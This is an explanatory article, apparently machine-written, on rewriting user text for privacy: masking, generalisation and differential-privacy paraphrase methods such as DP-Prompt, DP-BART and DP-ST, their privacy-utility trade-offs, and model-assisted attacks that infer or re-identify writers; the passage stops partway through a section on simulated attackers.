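# Paraphrasing user text to hide sensitive content: what privacy it gives and what meaning it costs

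## Why and how user text is rewritten before others see it

Privacy-preserving paraphrase uses a language model to rewrite what a person typed, so that whoever receives the text learns less about that person. It is needed because people describe their circumstances when they ask AI systems questions. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) lists health conditions, family relationships and financial pressure among the things users routinely reveal alongside their questions. The strongest models run on company servers, so the message leaves the user's device, and the company can store it, study it and sometimes pass it on. A second model, the rewriter, can produce a less revealing version for the next recipient. This usually removes some useful information, because the details that expose a person are often the ones needed to answer the question.

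### One prompt, four versions

Suppose an imaginary warehouse worker types this:

> I work nights in the warehouse at Brannock Foods and on 3 March I found out I have epilepsy. My daughter Nadia, who is six, lives with me every other week. Do I have to tell my manager about the diagnosis before I ask for day shifts?

A rewriter could treat it in any of these ways:

| Method | What the recipient gets |
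|---|---|
| Masking | I work nights in the warehouse at Brannock Foods and on [DATE] I found out I have epilepsy. My daughter [PERSON], who is six, lives with me every other week. Do I have to tell my manager about the diagnosis before I ask for day shifts? |
| Paraphrase | I'm on the night shift at Brannock Foods' warehouse and learned on 3 March that I'm epileptic. Every second week I have my six-year-old, Nadia. Must I let my boss know before requesting daytime hours? |
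| Generalisation | I work night shifts for a food company and recently found out I have a neurological condition. I have a young child. Do I have to tell my manager about the condition before I ask for day shifts? |
| Random perturbation | I work evenings in the factory at Brannock Meals and on 9 April I found out I have asthma. My cousin Nora, who is nine, stays with me every other month. Do I have to tell my landlord about the treatment before I ask for day trips? |

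Masking replaces each identifying phrase with a label. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that does this. The masked version above uses its categories: people, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. No category covers employers or diagnoses, so masking leaves in the two facts the worker would least want a stranger to know together. OpenAI warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool".

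Paraphrase in the narrow sense changes the wording and keeps the facts. It can hide only a recognisable style, which matters if the adversary has other writing by the same person. Researchers mostly use the word more loosely, to mean that a model rewords a text and also drops some of its details or makes them vaguer.

Generalisation, or coarsening, replaces a precise fact with a broader category. The version in the table also leaves out the child's name and the custody arrangement, which is suppression. The loss of detail makes the answer less useful to the worker. If the job involves driving a forklift, the duty to speak up may well depend on the risk of seizures, which can't be judged from "neurological condition" because the term also covers migraine.

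Random perturbation picks replacements at random, usually with similar words more likely to be chosen. It is the only one of the four approaches with a mathematical guarantee, but the example in the table makes it look better than it is. In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) ran a short message through six randomised rewriting methods. The writer of the message had used something once, found that it helped, and asked the reader not to share a name or email address. At the stricter of two settings, one method produced "I am being used by Asos" and another produced no text.

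### What a reader can work out

The worker never mentions a separation, but "every other week" strongly suggests one. Guessing such an unstated fact about the writer is called attribute inference. Re-identification means using outside information to link a supposedly anonymous text to a particular person. A shift supervisor at Brannock could probably do that from the masked version in seconds, while a stranger would have to search for the outside information first.

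Language models have made it easier to look for the person behind anonymous text, using details they infer from it. Schneier's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* quotes the summary of a study in which researchers had models infer where people live, what they do and what interests them "from a handful of comments", then search the web for a match.

### Three settings and their adversaries

How much protection a rewrite gives depends on who receives it. In the most personal arrangement, the rewriter runs on the user's own device and the adversary is the remote provider. In the version Huang and colleagues describe, a small trusted model reads the request, sends only a less revealing prompt to the remote model, and then combines the answer with the original request. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Without Telling*, assume an "honest-but-curious" provider, which follows the protocol and gives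 real help but may store every message and analyse them together. A follow-up question can therefore reveal what the first prompt hid. If the user has logged in, the provider also has an account name and perhaps payment card details, which rewriting the prompt can't hide. The rewrite can then only limit what else the provider learns about a customer it can already identify.

The device can disclose too much or remove too much. Sending Nadia's name is over-disclosure because the question does not need it. Deleting the mention of epilepsy may be over-removal. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) describes a case where avoiding one error leads to the other. A 67-year-old names the hospital that fitted a stent three months ago, mentions taking aspirin daily, and asks for advice on exercise. Those details can identify the patient even without a name,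 but a model that receives none of them cannot give useful advice.

Even without sensitive details, a request can reveal a purpose the user wants to hide. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a public-health authority wants to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Removing every name and number still leaves a request that points to an emergency. Across 100 tasks with sensitive values removed, a cloud model's top guess at the user's purpose was right 93 to 99 percent of the time. Their system reduced that rate to nearly zero by rewriting the whole problem in terms of another field, so that hospitals become computing jobs and supplies become processors, then translating the solution back on the user's device. This works for problems with a mathematical structure, but the warehouse worker's question about employment has no obvious equivalent in another field.

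In another arrangement, the provider already has the original conversations and rewrites them so that analysts can study usage without reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this, since renamed Anthropic Insights. A model summarises each conversation and is told to omit private information. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few accounts. A model describes each remaining group, again without private details, and another model removes any group whose description still contains them. The worker's prompt might be one of many conversations described together as "questions about disclosing illness at work". Tamkin and colleagues chose layers of filters, checked by testing, because they found formal guarantees hard to apply to rich textual descriptions.

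The adversary in this case is someone who reads the group descriptions. The public can now do so too, because in 2026 Anthropic ran studies for three outside research groups, on about 250,000 conversations each, and published the outputs. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) assumes a competent outsider who wants to identify someone and knows how the system works, including prompts much like the real ones. This person can use the open web, social media, public records and the most capable AI models available. The harms it lists include identity linkage (tying a named person to something they discussed with Claude) and attribute disclosure (learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person).

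Anthropic also considered an outsider who plants conversations in the system to make it expose someone else's, and judged the attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) treat this attacker as a serious threat, and much of their disagreement with Anthropic is about which attackers to plan for. Their attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their illness. They conclude that stacked filters are no substitute for a formal guarantee.

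When a data holder publishes individual rewritten texts, anyone can try to identify the writers, using whatever they can find, for as long as copies exist. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with some details redacted. Of the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work, and Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model with web search to look for it. The model found the publication in six cases, with each attempt costing under 50 cents and taking about four minutes. The attacker started with no private knowledge. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". *Large scale online deanonymization with LLMs* describes a later agent that identified 9 of the 125 scientists,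 by its makers' count.

European regulators have drawn the general lesson. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation from the European Data Protection Board, treat the same data as anonymous for one holder and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use. The draft offers three tests:

- No record isolation: the data contain no combination of attributes unique to one person.
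- No linkage: nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- No inference: the data support no specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual.

Data that pass all three tests count as anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. The board adds that re-identification typically gets easier with time, and recommends periodic reassessment. A data holder cannot recall a published text, even if reassessment shows that it is no longer anonymous.

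### Differential privacy

All of these judgements depend on guesses about what an adversary knows. Differential privacy (DP) avoids the guess by putting a limit on the rewriting procedure itself. Take two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one element, such as one person's row. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

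Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. When ε is zero, the output has the same distribution with either dataset, so nobody can learn anything from it about the element that differs. As ε grows, the privacy guarantee weakens. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) is the standard textbook.

This form needs a trusted party who holds everyone's data and adds the noise. Local differential privacy does without one, because each person randomises their own data before it leaves their hands. The condition then covers any two possible inputs x and x′ and any output z:

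Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = z]

Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, stress how much stricter this standard is. If x is the worker's question and x′ is a request for a pancake recipe, then at a small ε any given output must be nearly as likely to come from one as from the other. A rewrite that met this standard would be of little use to a model answering the question. Many word-replacement methods therefore adopt metric DP, which multiplies ε by the distance between the two inputs. This keeps similar words such as "epilepsy" and "migraine" hard to tell apart but allows "epilepsy" to be distinguished from "pancake".

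The simplest local method predates the theory by decades. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) traces it to Warner's 1965 work on surveys and notes a later version in Google's Chrome browser. Suppose a survey asks whether people have ever stolen anything, and each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer yes for heads or no for tails. Respondents answer truthfully half the time and give the true answer by chance in half of the remaining cases, so each answer is true with probability 3/4.

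Someone who has stolen answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not does so with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, and the same holds in reverse for a "no", so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, about 1.1. An interviewer who put the chance of theft at 10 percent beforehand should put it at 25 percent after a "yes", so the respondent can still plausibly deny it. The survey can still estimate how common theft is. *A Statistical Overview on Data Privacy* (2020) shows that if a share θ of the population has stolen, the expected share of yeses is 0.25 + 0.5θ, so 40 percent yeses give an estimate of 30 percent.

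For any ε, the respondent tells the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 10 that is 99.995 percent, so the coin almost never changes the answer. The method also needs answers from many people, because the noise cancels out only when they are averaged, and a remote model may have only one prompt to work from.

A stated ε means little unless the reader knows the protected unit, which is the thing that may change while the output stays almost as likely. In the survey, the unit is one person's answer. In rewritten text, it may be a single word, a token (the word or word fragment that a language model handles as one piece), a document, or everything a person contributes. The same ε is a much weaker guarantee when it covers a word than when it covers everything from one person.

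Composition connects these units, because privacy budgets add up across successive words in a document and across successive releases about the same person. For example, when the same respondent answers the survey question twice, with fresh coins each time, the probability of two yeses is 9/16 if the person has stolen and 1/16 if not. The ratio is 9, so ε is 2 ln 3.

DP also has a post-processing property: further computation on the output preserves the guarantee as long as it doesn't use the original text. A second model can therefore repair the grammar of a perturbed prompt without increasing ε, if it receives only the perturbed version. The same property covers anything an attacker computes from the output, so the guarantee also holds against attack models that haven't been built yet. When ε is large, though, the guarantee is weak and doesn't rule out an attacker learning a lot about the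 original text.

### Task utility and user intent

Rewriting is judged not only on privacy but also on task utility, which is how well the rewritten text still serves its intended use and which varies with the setting. For general requests, Huang and colleagues count how often the answer obtained through a rewrite matches or beats the answer to the unprotected prompt. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with a known mix of topics, and it recovered the mix with 94 percent accuracy. Clio can do well on this test while keeping almost nothing of what any one user meant.

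User intent is what the writer wanted to ask, convey or achieve, including tone and emphasis. A rewriter could shorten the worker's prompt to "What must employees disclose about medical conditions?", and a remote model could answer that correctly and fully. But the worker wanted to know whether to mention their condition before asking for day shifts, and may well have been afraid of losing the job. A local model that still has the original prompt can adapt the answer to that worry, while a researcher who downloads a published dataset has only the rewritten text.

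Some researchers would trust rewritten text only with a proved bound, ε, on privacy loss. Others would keep rewriting until a simulated attacker fails. A third group would send only the details that the task needs, and sceptics would not rely on rewritten text at all. These groups disagree about what ε means for a whole paraphrase, how much real attackers recover, how much of the task and the user's intent survives rewriting, and who should decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

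## The case for rewriting with a provable privacy bound

Researchers who insist on a proved bound do so because the writer acts only once, while an attacker can keep trying. Anyone who receives a rewritten text can store it and attack it again in ten years, with better models and more outside information. A bound that covers every possible attacker also covers those later attempts, whereas the failure of today's attackers gives no assurance about them.

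The standard cautionary example is from August 2006, when AOL released its users' search logs with random numbers in place of names. Many users could still be identified from their searches, and class action lawsuits followed. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) cites this as a typical failure of improvised protection. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues, 2019) calls pattern matching, ad hoc filters and anonymisation "provably non-private", because the designer of a filter cannot anticipate what else an attacker will know.

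A filter can also pass a test against one kind of attack and fail a test against another. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* distinguishes re-identification from reconstruction, which recovers the underlying data almost perfectly, and from tracing, which only shows whether a given person is in the dataset. Tracing can still cause harm, for example by revealing that someone is on an abortion clinic's patient list.

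Differential privacy (DP) deals with outside knowledge by a short piece of algebra. Suppose an attacker has the rewritten text z and is weighing two possible originals, x and x′. By Bayes' rule,

odds of x over x′ after seeing z = (odds before) × Pr[M(x) = z] / Pr[M(x′) = z] ≤ (odds before) × e^ε

The rewritten text can multiply an attacker's odds that the user wrote one thing rather than another by at most e^ε, whatever else the attacker knows or later learns. If a colleague thinks it equally likely that the warehouse worker wrote "epilepsy" or "migraine", then at ε = 1 the rewrite can raise the probability of "epilepsy" to at most 73 percent, whatever software the colleague uses. At ε = 10, the limit is so close to certainty that it offers practically no protection.

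Dwork and Roth credit differential privacy (DP) with "automatic neutralization of linkage attacks", including attacks that use future datasets. *Dealing with Linkage Attacks using Differential Privacy* (2024) quotes this claim and argues that practitioners need some qualifications to it. An obvious qualification is that the bound limits only what the rewrite adds to what a reader already knows. DP can't hide a user's diagnosis from a colleague who has already heard about it.

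The hard part is building a rewriter that satisfies the inequality at a small ε and still produces usable text. Researchers in this field have mostly tried to find a better place to add the randomness.

### Noise on single words

Feyisetan and colleagues at Amazon considered a company that collects one word from each user and wants to pass the words to an analyst, who needs only each word's general sense. Under ordinary local DP, every word would need a real chance of turning into any other word in the dictionary, so the output would nearly always be irrelevant.

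They therefore adopted metric DP, which other researchers had developed for location data. To measure the distance between words, the method uses a word embedding, which assigns each word a vector (a list of numbers) so that words with similar meanings lie close together. For each word w it then does the following:

1. Look up the word's vector, φ(w).
2. Add a random vector N. The probability density of N is proportional to exp(−ε‖N‖), so any single point is less likely to be the landing place the further it lies from the original word.
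3. Output the word whose own vector is nearest to the result.

The jump goes in a random direction, and its average length is the number of dimensions divided by ε. With 50-dimensional vectors and ε = 10, a word moves an average distance of 5 before the method finds its nearest neighbour.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. The density of landing at a point z from the word w is proportional to exp(−ε‖z − φ(w)‖), and the density from another word w′ has the same form. The distances from z to the two words differ by at most the distance between the words, so the ratio of the densities is at most exp(ε‖φ(w) − φ(w′)‖). This bound holds at every point, so it also holds for the whole region that leads to a given output word. For a longer text, the method treats each word separately and the distances add up.

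When Feyisetan and colleagues trained binary classifiers on text altered in this way, performance fell by less than 2 percent. They were more careful about privacy than some later users of the method, and wrote that the work "makes no claim to provide privacy guarantees in the traditional sense". Their reason was that the meaning of a given ε depends on how far apart the embedding places words.

Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, found several faults in this family of methods, including that the output always has as many words as the input. A four-word text produces a four-word output with probability 1, and a five-word text does so with probability 0. Differential privacy for this pair would require 1 ≤ e^ε × 0, which is false for every ε, so the guarantee can cover only pairs of texts with equal length. *1-Diffractor* (2024), which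 presents a later method of the same type, acknowledges that the output reveals the number of words.

Metric DP also makes it hard to see how fast the privacy loss grows with text length. If each word contributes a factor of up to e^ε, a text of n words contributes up to e^(nε). Longer texts are further apart, so this growth is counted in the distance and the reported ε stays small. Mattern and colleagues compare "Today I feel great" with "I feel great today", whose writers differ in where they put the time. If both writers then add that they will get a coffee, the measured distance between the texts will probably increase, although neither has revealed anything more about their style.

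The method replaces each word without regard to its neighbours, so it often changes the part of speech, for example by putting an adjective where a noun should be. Mattern and colleagues found that this happened to 17.3 percent of words at ε = 8 and 7.8 percent at ε = 10. The method also leaves word order and sentence length unchanged, and earlier research had shown that sentence structure alone can be enough to identify an author.

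To see how much this mattered, they took IMDb film reviews by ten prolific reviewers and trained a classifier to tell the reviewers apart. They let this attacker train on rewritten reviews, reasonably assuming that anyone could run the rewriting method to make examples. They scored the results from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect classification. The attacker scored 0.98 on the original reviews and 0.90 after word replacement at ε = 10. At ε = 6 it fell to 0.58, but a second classifier, which judged whether each review was favourable, fell from 0.71 to 0.22. The formal guarantee held throughout, even though the reviews at ε = 6 were almost useless and their writers were still fairly easy to identify.

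Mattern and colleagues concluded that a rewriter must be able to change the whole sentence. Researchers have done this in two ways, by adding noise to a sentence's internal representation or by randomising the choice of each new word.

### Noise on a whole sentence

*ADePT* (Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy, 2021) uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first learns to compress a sentence into a vector and the second learns to reconstruct the sentence from it. ADePT shrinks the vector if its length exceeds a limit C, adds random noise, and has the second network write a sentence from the result. The limit caps the distance between the vectors of any two sentences, and therefore how much noise is needed to make them hard to tell apart. The second network has no access to the original sentence, so by the post-processing property its rewriting causes no further privacy loss.

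One draw of noise covers the whole sentence, and the output can differ from the input in length and word order. ADePT turned a request for flights on "january first 1992 from boston to san francisco" into one for flights on Thursday from Dallas to San Francisco. The new request is a good training example for a travel assistant but useless as a message from someone who wants to leave from Boston. Another request came back garbled, as "show all flights flights flights boston to any time".

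Krishna and colleagues noticed that noise could change what the user was asking for, so they labeled each sentence with the user's intent, such as buying a ticket, and had the network produce a new label along with the new sentence. The new label fits the new sentence but may no longer match what the user wanted. Their privacy proof also contained an error, and Habernal (2021) showed in *When differential privacy meets NLP* that ADePT as published was not differentially private.

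Igamberdiev and Habernal (2023), in *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy*, corrected the error and replaced the small network with BART, a larger pretrained model. BART produces better text, but it represents each token with 768 numbers, so the noise has to hide 15,360 numbers for a 20-token text.

DP-BART first forces each number in a text's vector into the range from −C to C, with C = 0.1. The greatest possible distance between two texts' vectors is then 2C√n, or about 24.8, where n is the number of entries in each vector. It then prunes the vectors, setting the same 76 percent of entries to zero for every text, and retrains the model on public data to work without them. This leaves 3,640 entries and a greatest distance of about 12.1, so the same ε requires roughly half as much noise. The best version also trains the model to write from noisy vectors.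 With the type of noise that worked best, the guarantee adds a small allowance δ, here 0.00001, to the probability bound.

This design is attractive because nobody has to decide which words are sensitive. It protects the entire document, including turns of phrase that no masking tool would remove. But the noise has to hide each document among all possible documents, and Igamberdiev and Habernal point out that even 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 allow 10^60 different texts.

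They measured the damage by training classifiers on rewritten text and testing them on originals. They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. On Snips, a collection of short requests to a voice assistant, F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.65 at ε = 500. On about two million Amazon reviews, it was 0.82 at ε = 250 and 0.33 at ε = 100. They judged even their lowest ε too high for real-world use.

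The experiments also kept only the first 20 tokens of each text. Even without noise, this truncation lowered the score on film reviews from 0.86 to 0.72. The warehouse worker's prompt has 47 words, so truncating it this way would remove the question.

### Random choice of each token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and randomly draws one token according to those probabilities. Mattern and colleagues saw that this randomness could provide the privacy guarantee. Their system, which later papers call DP-Paraphrase, is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of sentences where the first implies the second. Utpala and colleagues' DP-Prompt skips this special training and prompts a general-purpose model to paraphrase the document.

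If token v has score u_v, a model sampling at temperature T chooses it with probability

p(v) = exp(u_v/T) / Σ_j exp(u_j/T)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one favours the top-scoring tokens.

The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007, is a standard DP tool for choosing from a list. It picks option v with probability proportional to exp(ε·u_v/(2Δ)), where u_v is the option's score and Δ is the most that any option's score can change when one private input replaces another. This matches the formula for sampling at temperature T if 1/T = ε/(2Δ), so such sampling is an exponential mechanism with ε = 2Δ/T.

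This is useful only if Δ has a known limit, and a model's raw scores have no known limit. DP-Prompt therefore clips the scores, raising any below b1 to b1 and lowering any above b2 to b2. Replacing one document with another can then change a score by at most b2 − b1.

The bound follows directly. Let D and D′ be any two documents, with scores u and u′ for the next token, and suppose the model has written the same paraphrase so far from each. Then

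Pr[v given D] / Pr[v given D′] = exp((u_v − u′_v)/T) × [Σ_j exp(u′_j/T) / Σ_j exp(u_j/T)]

The first factor is at most exp((b2 − b1)/T). In the second, each term in the numerator is at most exp((b2 − b1)/T) times the matching term in the denominator, so the second factor has the same bound. Their product is at most exp(2(b2 − b1)/T) for one token. The factor of 2 appears because changing the document can raise the chosen token's score and lower the scores of all other tokens at the same time.

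The probability of a whole paraphrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. For n tokens the ratio is therefore at most exp(2n(b2 − b1)/T), which means that

ε = 2n(b2 − b1)/T

This theorem is from Utpala and colleagues. The appendix restates it without the 2, but the proof there includes it. The number of tokens in the paraphrase is n, so the original can have any length. The theorem also requires the model to sample from its full vocabulary. Many systems sample only from the 40 or so most likely tokens because the text reads better, but a token on the shortlist for one document may be off it for another, so its probability can be positive for the first and zero for the second.

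The same bound is still in use. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) relies on clipped scores and temperature in the same way, and *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) derives an equivalent limit for the messages that AI agents write. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and samples at T = 1.75, which gives a bound of 2/1.75, or about 1.14, per token and about 57 for fifty tokens.

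The formula also shows why low budgets produce nonsense. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the one right token has the top score b2 while all the others have the bottom score b1. For the right token to have even a 50 percent chance, exp((b2 − b1)/T) must be about 50,000. That takes an ε of 2 ln 50,000, or roughly 21.6, for this one token. At ε = 10 per token, its chance is about 0.3 percent. Often several words would fit in a given place, which helps a little, but to produce a coherent sentence the model must avoid tens of thousands of wrong tokens at each position.

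Mattern and colleagues reported a clearly better trade-off than word replacement offered. The attacker who scored 0.98 on the original film reviews scored between 0.62 and 0.66 on paraphrases, while the classifier for favourable reviews still scored at least 0.40. But the privacy settings they list are hard to reconcile with the fluency they report. They give the paraphraser's ε as 1/T, with values from 0.05 to 10, and say that the token scores lie between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.05 the temperature is 20, so the most likely token can be only 1.05 times as likely as the least likely one, and GPT-2 would write almost random tokens. Yet by their own measure of fluency, these paraphrases read slightly better than the original reviews.

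The paraphraser tested in the experiment seems unlikely to have worked under those limits. The experiment is good evidence that rewriting whole sentences hides authors better than swapping words, but much weaker evidence that a rewriter can do so while keeping ε small.

### DP-Prompt's results in 2023

In DP-Prompt's best-known experiment, Utpala and colleagues used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, to rewrite 15,000 IMDB film reviews and 17,336 Yelp business reviews. Each set was written by ten authors. They measured utility by how well a classifier could tell positive reviews from negative ones after rewriting. The attacker tried to identify the author.

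They varied the attacker in two ways. A static attacker learns from original reviews only, and an adaptive one learns from rewritten reviews. Either could work from the text itself or from embeddings, which here are vectors that summarise whole reviews. At a temperature of 1.5, the sentiment scores were the same as for the original reviews, and author identification fell as follows:

| Reviews and attacker's input | Author F1 on originals | Fall, static attacker | Fall, adaptive attacker |
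|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, embeddings | 0.93 | 46% | 25% |
| IMDB, text | 0.99 | 54% | 10% |
| Yelp, embeddings | 0.86 | 53% | 29% |
| Yelp, text | 0.97 | 73% | 24% |

The abstract reports the result in the first row, but gives it as 26 percent instead of 25. The second row matters more to a film reviewer worried about being identified. An adaptive attacker with the text still scored about 0.89, while random guessing among ten authors would score about 0.1. Such an attacker only has to run the same prompt on some reviews whose authors are known.

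This experiment also did not test the theorem, because GPT-3.5 did not expose its scores and Utpala and colleagues could not clip them. They argue that the guarantee still holds because a computer can only store numbers up to some size. That may be true, but it gives no useful value for ε, and this approach was meant to provide one. They also ran GPT-3.5 only once per setting, although repeated runs with smaller models gave stable results.

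A more basic problem is that GPT-3.5 ran on OpenAI's servers, so the user had to upload the original document to get a private version of it. Utpala and colleagues acknowledge that this "defeats the fundamental motivation" of local DP, which is to avoid having to trust whoever collects the data. They present the GPT-3.5 results as a demonstration of what a strong model could do, and also tested six open models with up to seven billion parameters, small enough for a user to run.

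None of the open models kept the full sentiment score, even at a temperature of 0.75. The best was Flan-T5, with three billion parameters. With clipping at that temperature, an adaptive attacker working from embeddings scored 0.34 on the IMDB reviews, and the sentiment classifier scored 0.72. At 1.5, both were close to guessing, with the attacker at 0.13 and the classifier at 0.52. Small models have improved a great deal since 2023, so a repeat of the experiment would probably preserve more of the sentiment. It wouldn't improve the privacy guarantee, because ε depends only on the number of tokens, the clipping limits and the temperature.

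A good paraphrase also keeps the facts. One Yelp reviewer praised an eight-dollar cocktail and the seared tuna, complained about a $3.25 club soda, and mentioned having no phone signal. GPT-3.5's paraphrase changed the style but kept all these details. Anyone who knew that evening's diners could still guess the author. Utpala and colleagues warn that DP-Prompt may leave in postcodes, bank details or a writer's gender, and suggest telling the model to replace such details with an "X".

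### Words in context, and facts from a public list

*DP-MLM* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues, 2024) returns to replacing words one at a time, but takes context into account. It uses a masked language model, which learns by filling in gaps in sentences. The method hides each token in turn, shows the model the original sentence next to the partly rewritten one, clips the scores for candidate replacements, and draws one at the temperature that ε requires. It rewrote "The cat sat on the mat" as "The kitten slept on the pillow", but produced "A boy sat across the bench" when the model wasn't shown the original alongside.

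The proof still holds when the model is shown the sentence it is supposed to hide, because clipping and random choice limit how much anything in the model's input can influence its output. The total privacy bound is nε for n tokens, as with DP-Prompt.

DP-MLM keeps more of the meaning at low privacy budgets than DP-Paraphrase or DP-Prompt. With ε = 10 per token, a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews was right 68.5 percent of the time with DP-MLM, 58.6 percent with DP-Paraphrase and 50.9 percent with DP-Prompt, against 95.7 percent with the original text. However, DP-MLM also leaves authors easier to identify. On Yelp reviews by ten people, an adaptive attacker scored 62 out of 100 against DP-MLM at that budget and 19 against DP-Prompt, compared with 87 on the originals.

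Part of the reason may be that the tested version leaves common words such as "the" and "my" unchanged, and the way a writer uses these words can help identify them. Words copied unchanged also have no deniability, so strictly speaking the guarantee for the whole text doesn't apply to that version. DP-MLM also normally replaces each token with exactly one other, so the earlier objection about length applies here too. Meisenbacher and colleagues offer a variant that can add and delete tokens, but its epsilon can be up to twice as large, which weakens the guarantee.

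*Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025) presents DP-ST, a method that uses the privacy budget only on a text's main facts. It extracts these as triples of subject, verb and object, such as "Mark Zuckerberg, founded, Facebook". It also has 13.4 million triples from public web pages, sorted into clusters by meaning. For each private triple, it finds the nearest cluster and uses the exponential mechanism to draw a public triple from it, with more similar triples more likely to be drawn. A language model then writes a new text from the public triples alone, so this last step doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

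The result usually reads well because a model wrote it from scratch, but it may have little to do with the original. A customer of the photo shop Jessops wrote that they now had six photo books, that the price was competitive and the delivery excellent, and that they would recommend the service to anyone. DP-ST's version began "It was a great experience for young person" and ended with the writer being proud. Anything the extraction step misses is lost, as the price and delivery were here. If that step finds no triples, DP-ST returns the original text unaltered, which is an alarming default for a privacy tool.

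DP-ST achieves this by relaxing the local guarantee to cover only triples in the same cluster. With 200,000 clusters, the average cluster has 67 members. DP-ST chooses the cluster without randomness, so a reader who recognises it learns roughly what the writer was talking about. If "I have epilepsy" falls into a cluster of statements about illnesses, the output will still reveal that the writer has an illness, but not which one.

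This unprotected step is probably the main reason the text stays on topic. At the strictest setting in the experiments, a typical document of 50 words would have a total ε of 5. If it yields five triples, each gets an ε of 1. A perfect match is then only 1.65 times as likely to be drawn as an unrelated triple, so the draw within the cluster is close to picking at random.

DP-ST was the only method in its comparison that, on average, reduced the attacker's accuracy by a larger proportion than it reduced utility. But GPT-4o mini's grades for qualities such as fluency and clarity made up the entire utility score for three of the five datasets and half of it for the other two. A clear, fluent text can get high grades even if it misrepresents what the writer said.

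Li and colleagues ran all six systems on the message from the person who had used something once and wanted their name and email address kept private. The table shows extracts from the outputs at two settings:

| Method | What it randomises | At ε = 1000 | At ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADePT | Sentence vector | "sues run barcelona because now provided 80" | "more growing app" |
| DP-BART | Sentence vector | "Click here to view the latest edition" | No text |
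| DP-Paraphrase | Each new token | "foggy skies violence" | "used one person" |
| DP-Prompt | Each new token | The original message, with fewer capitals | "Imagesated was 70 contacts too" |
| DP-MLM | Each replaced token | "only considered it once and it acted!" | "only surprised it once and it ant!" |
| DP-ST | Each extracted fact | "I have used it." | "I am being used by Asos." |

The same ε does not give the same protection in every row, and Li and colleagues built an audit to compare what the methods actually reveal. Even with that caveat, DP-Prompt stands out because it either repeats the message or destroys it.

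A defender of proved bounds can argue that if no readable version of a message satisfies a small ε, the message may be too revealing to send, and it is better to know that than to trust a fluent paraphrase. Anyone who still wants usable text has to accept a narrower guarantee. Igamberdiev and Habernal suggest hiding each text only among the others in a particular dataset, which would need much less noise. The protection would then depend on how many other people's texts the dataset contains, and a user sending a single prompt to a remote model has no other texts to hide it among.

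## The case for rewriting until a simulated attacker fails

Other researchers give up the proved bound and start from a particular attack, in which a capable language model reads ordinary remarks and guesses facts about their writer. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try this, so the researchers run the attack themselves, find the remarks that revealed those facts, change them and run the attack again. Most of the text can stay unchanged, so it should remain readable.

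*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach and DP-Prompt on the same synthetic Reddit comments. With ε set to 100, DP-Prompt made the attacker fail 95 percent of the time, but its output scored only 1.5 out of 100 for word overlap with the original. Rewriting against a simulated attacker made the attacker fail 64 percent of the time, and its output scored 58. DP-Prompt destroyed the text here, and an ε that large gives no useful privacy guarantee.

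### What a model can guess from a comment

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, measured how well the attack works. They spent about 112 hours labelling 520 public Reddit profiles for eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then had nine language models guess the same attributes from the users' comments. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2 percent of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as the human labellers.

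The clues are often things a writer wouldn't think of as personal. In one example, a commenter complained about an intersection where they always got stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the commenter in Melbourne, because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre.

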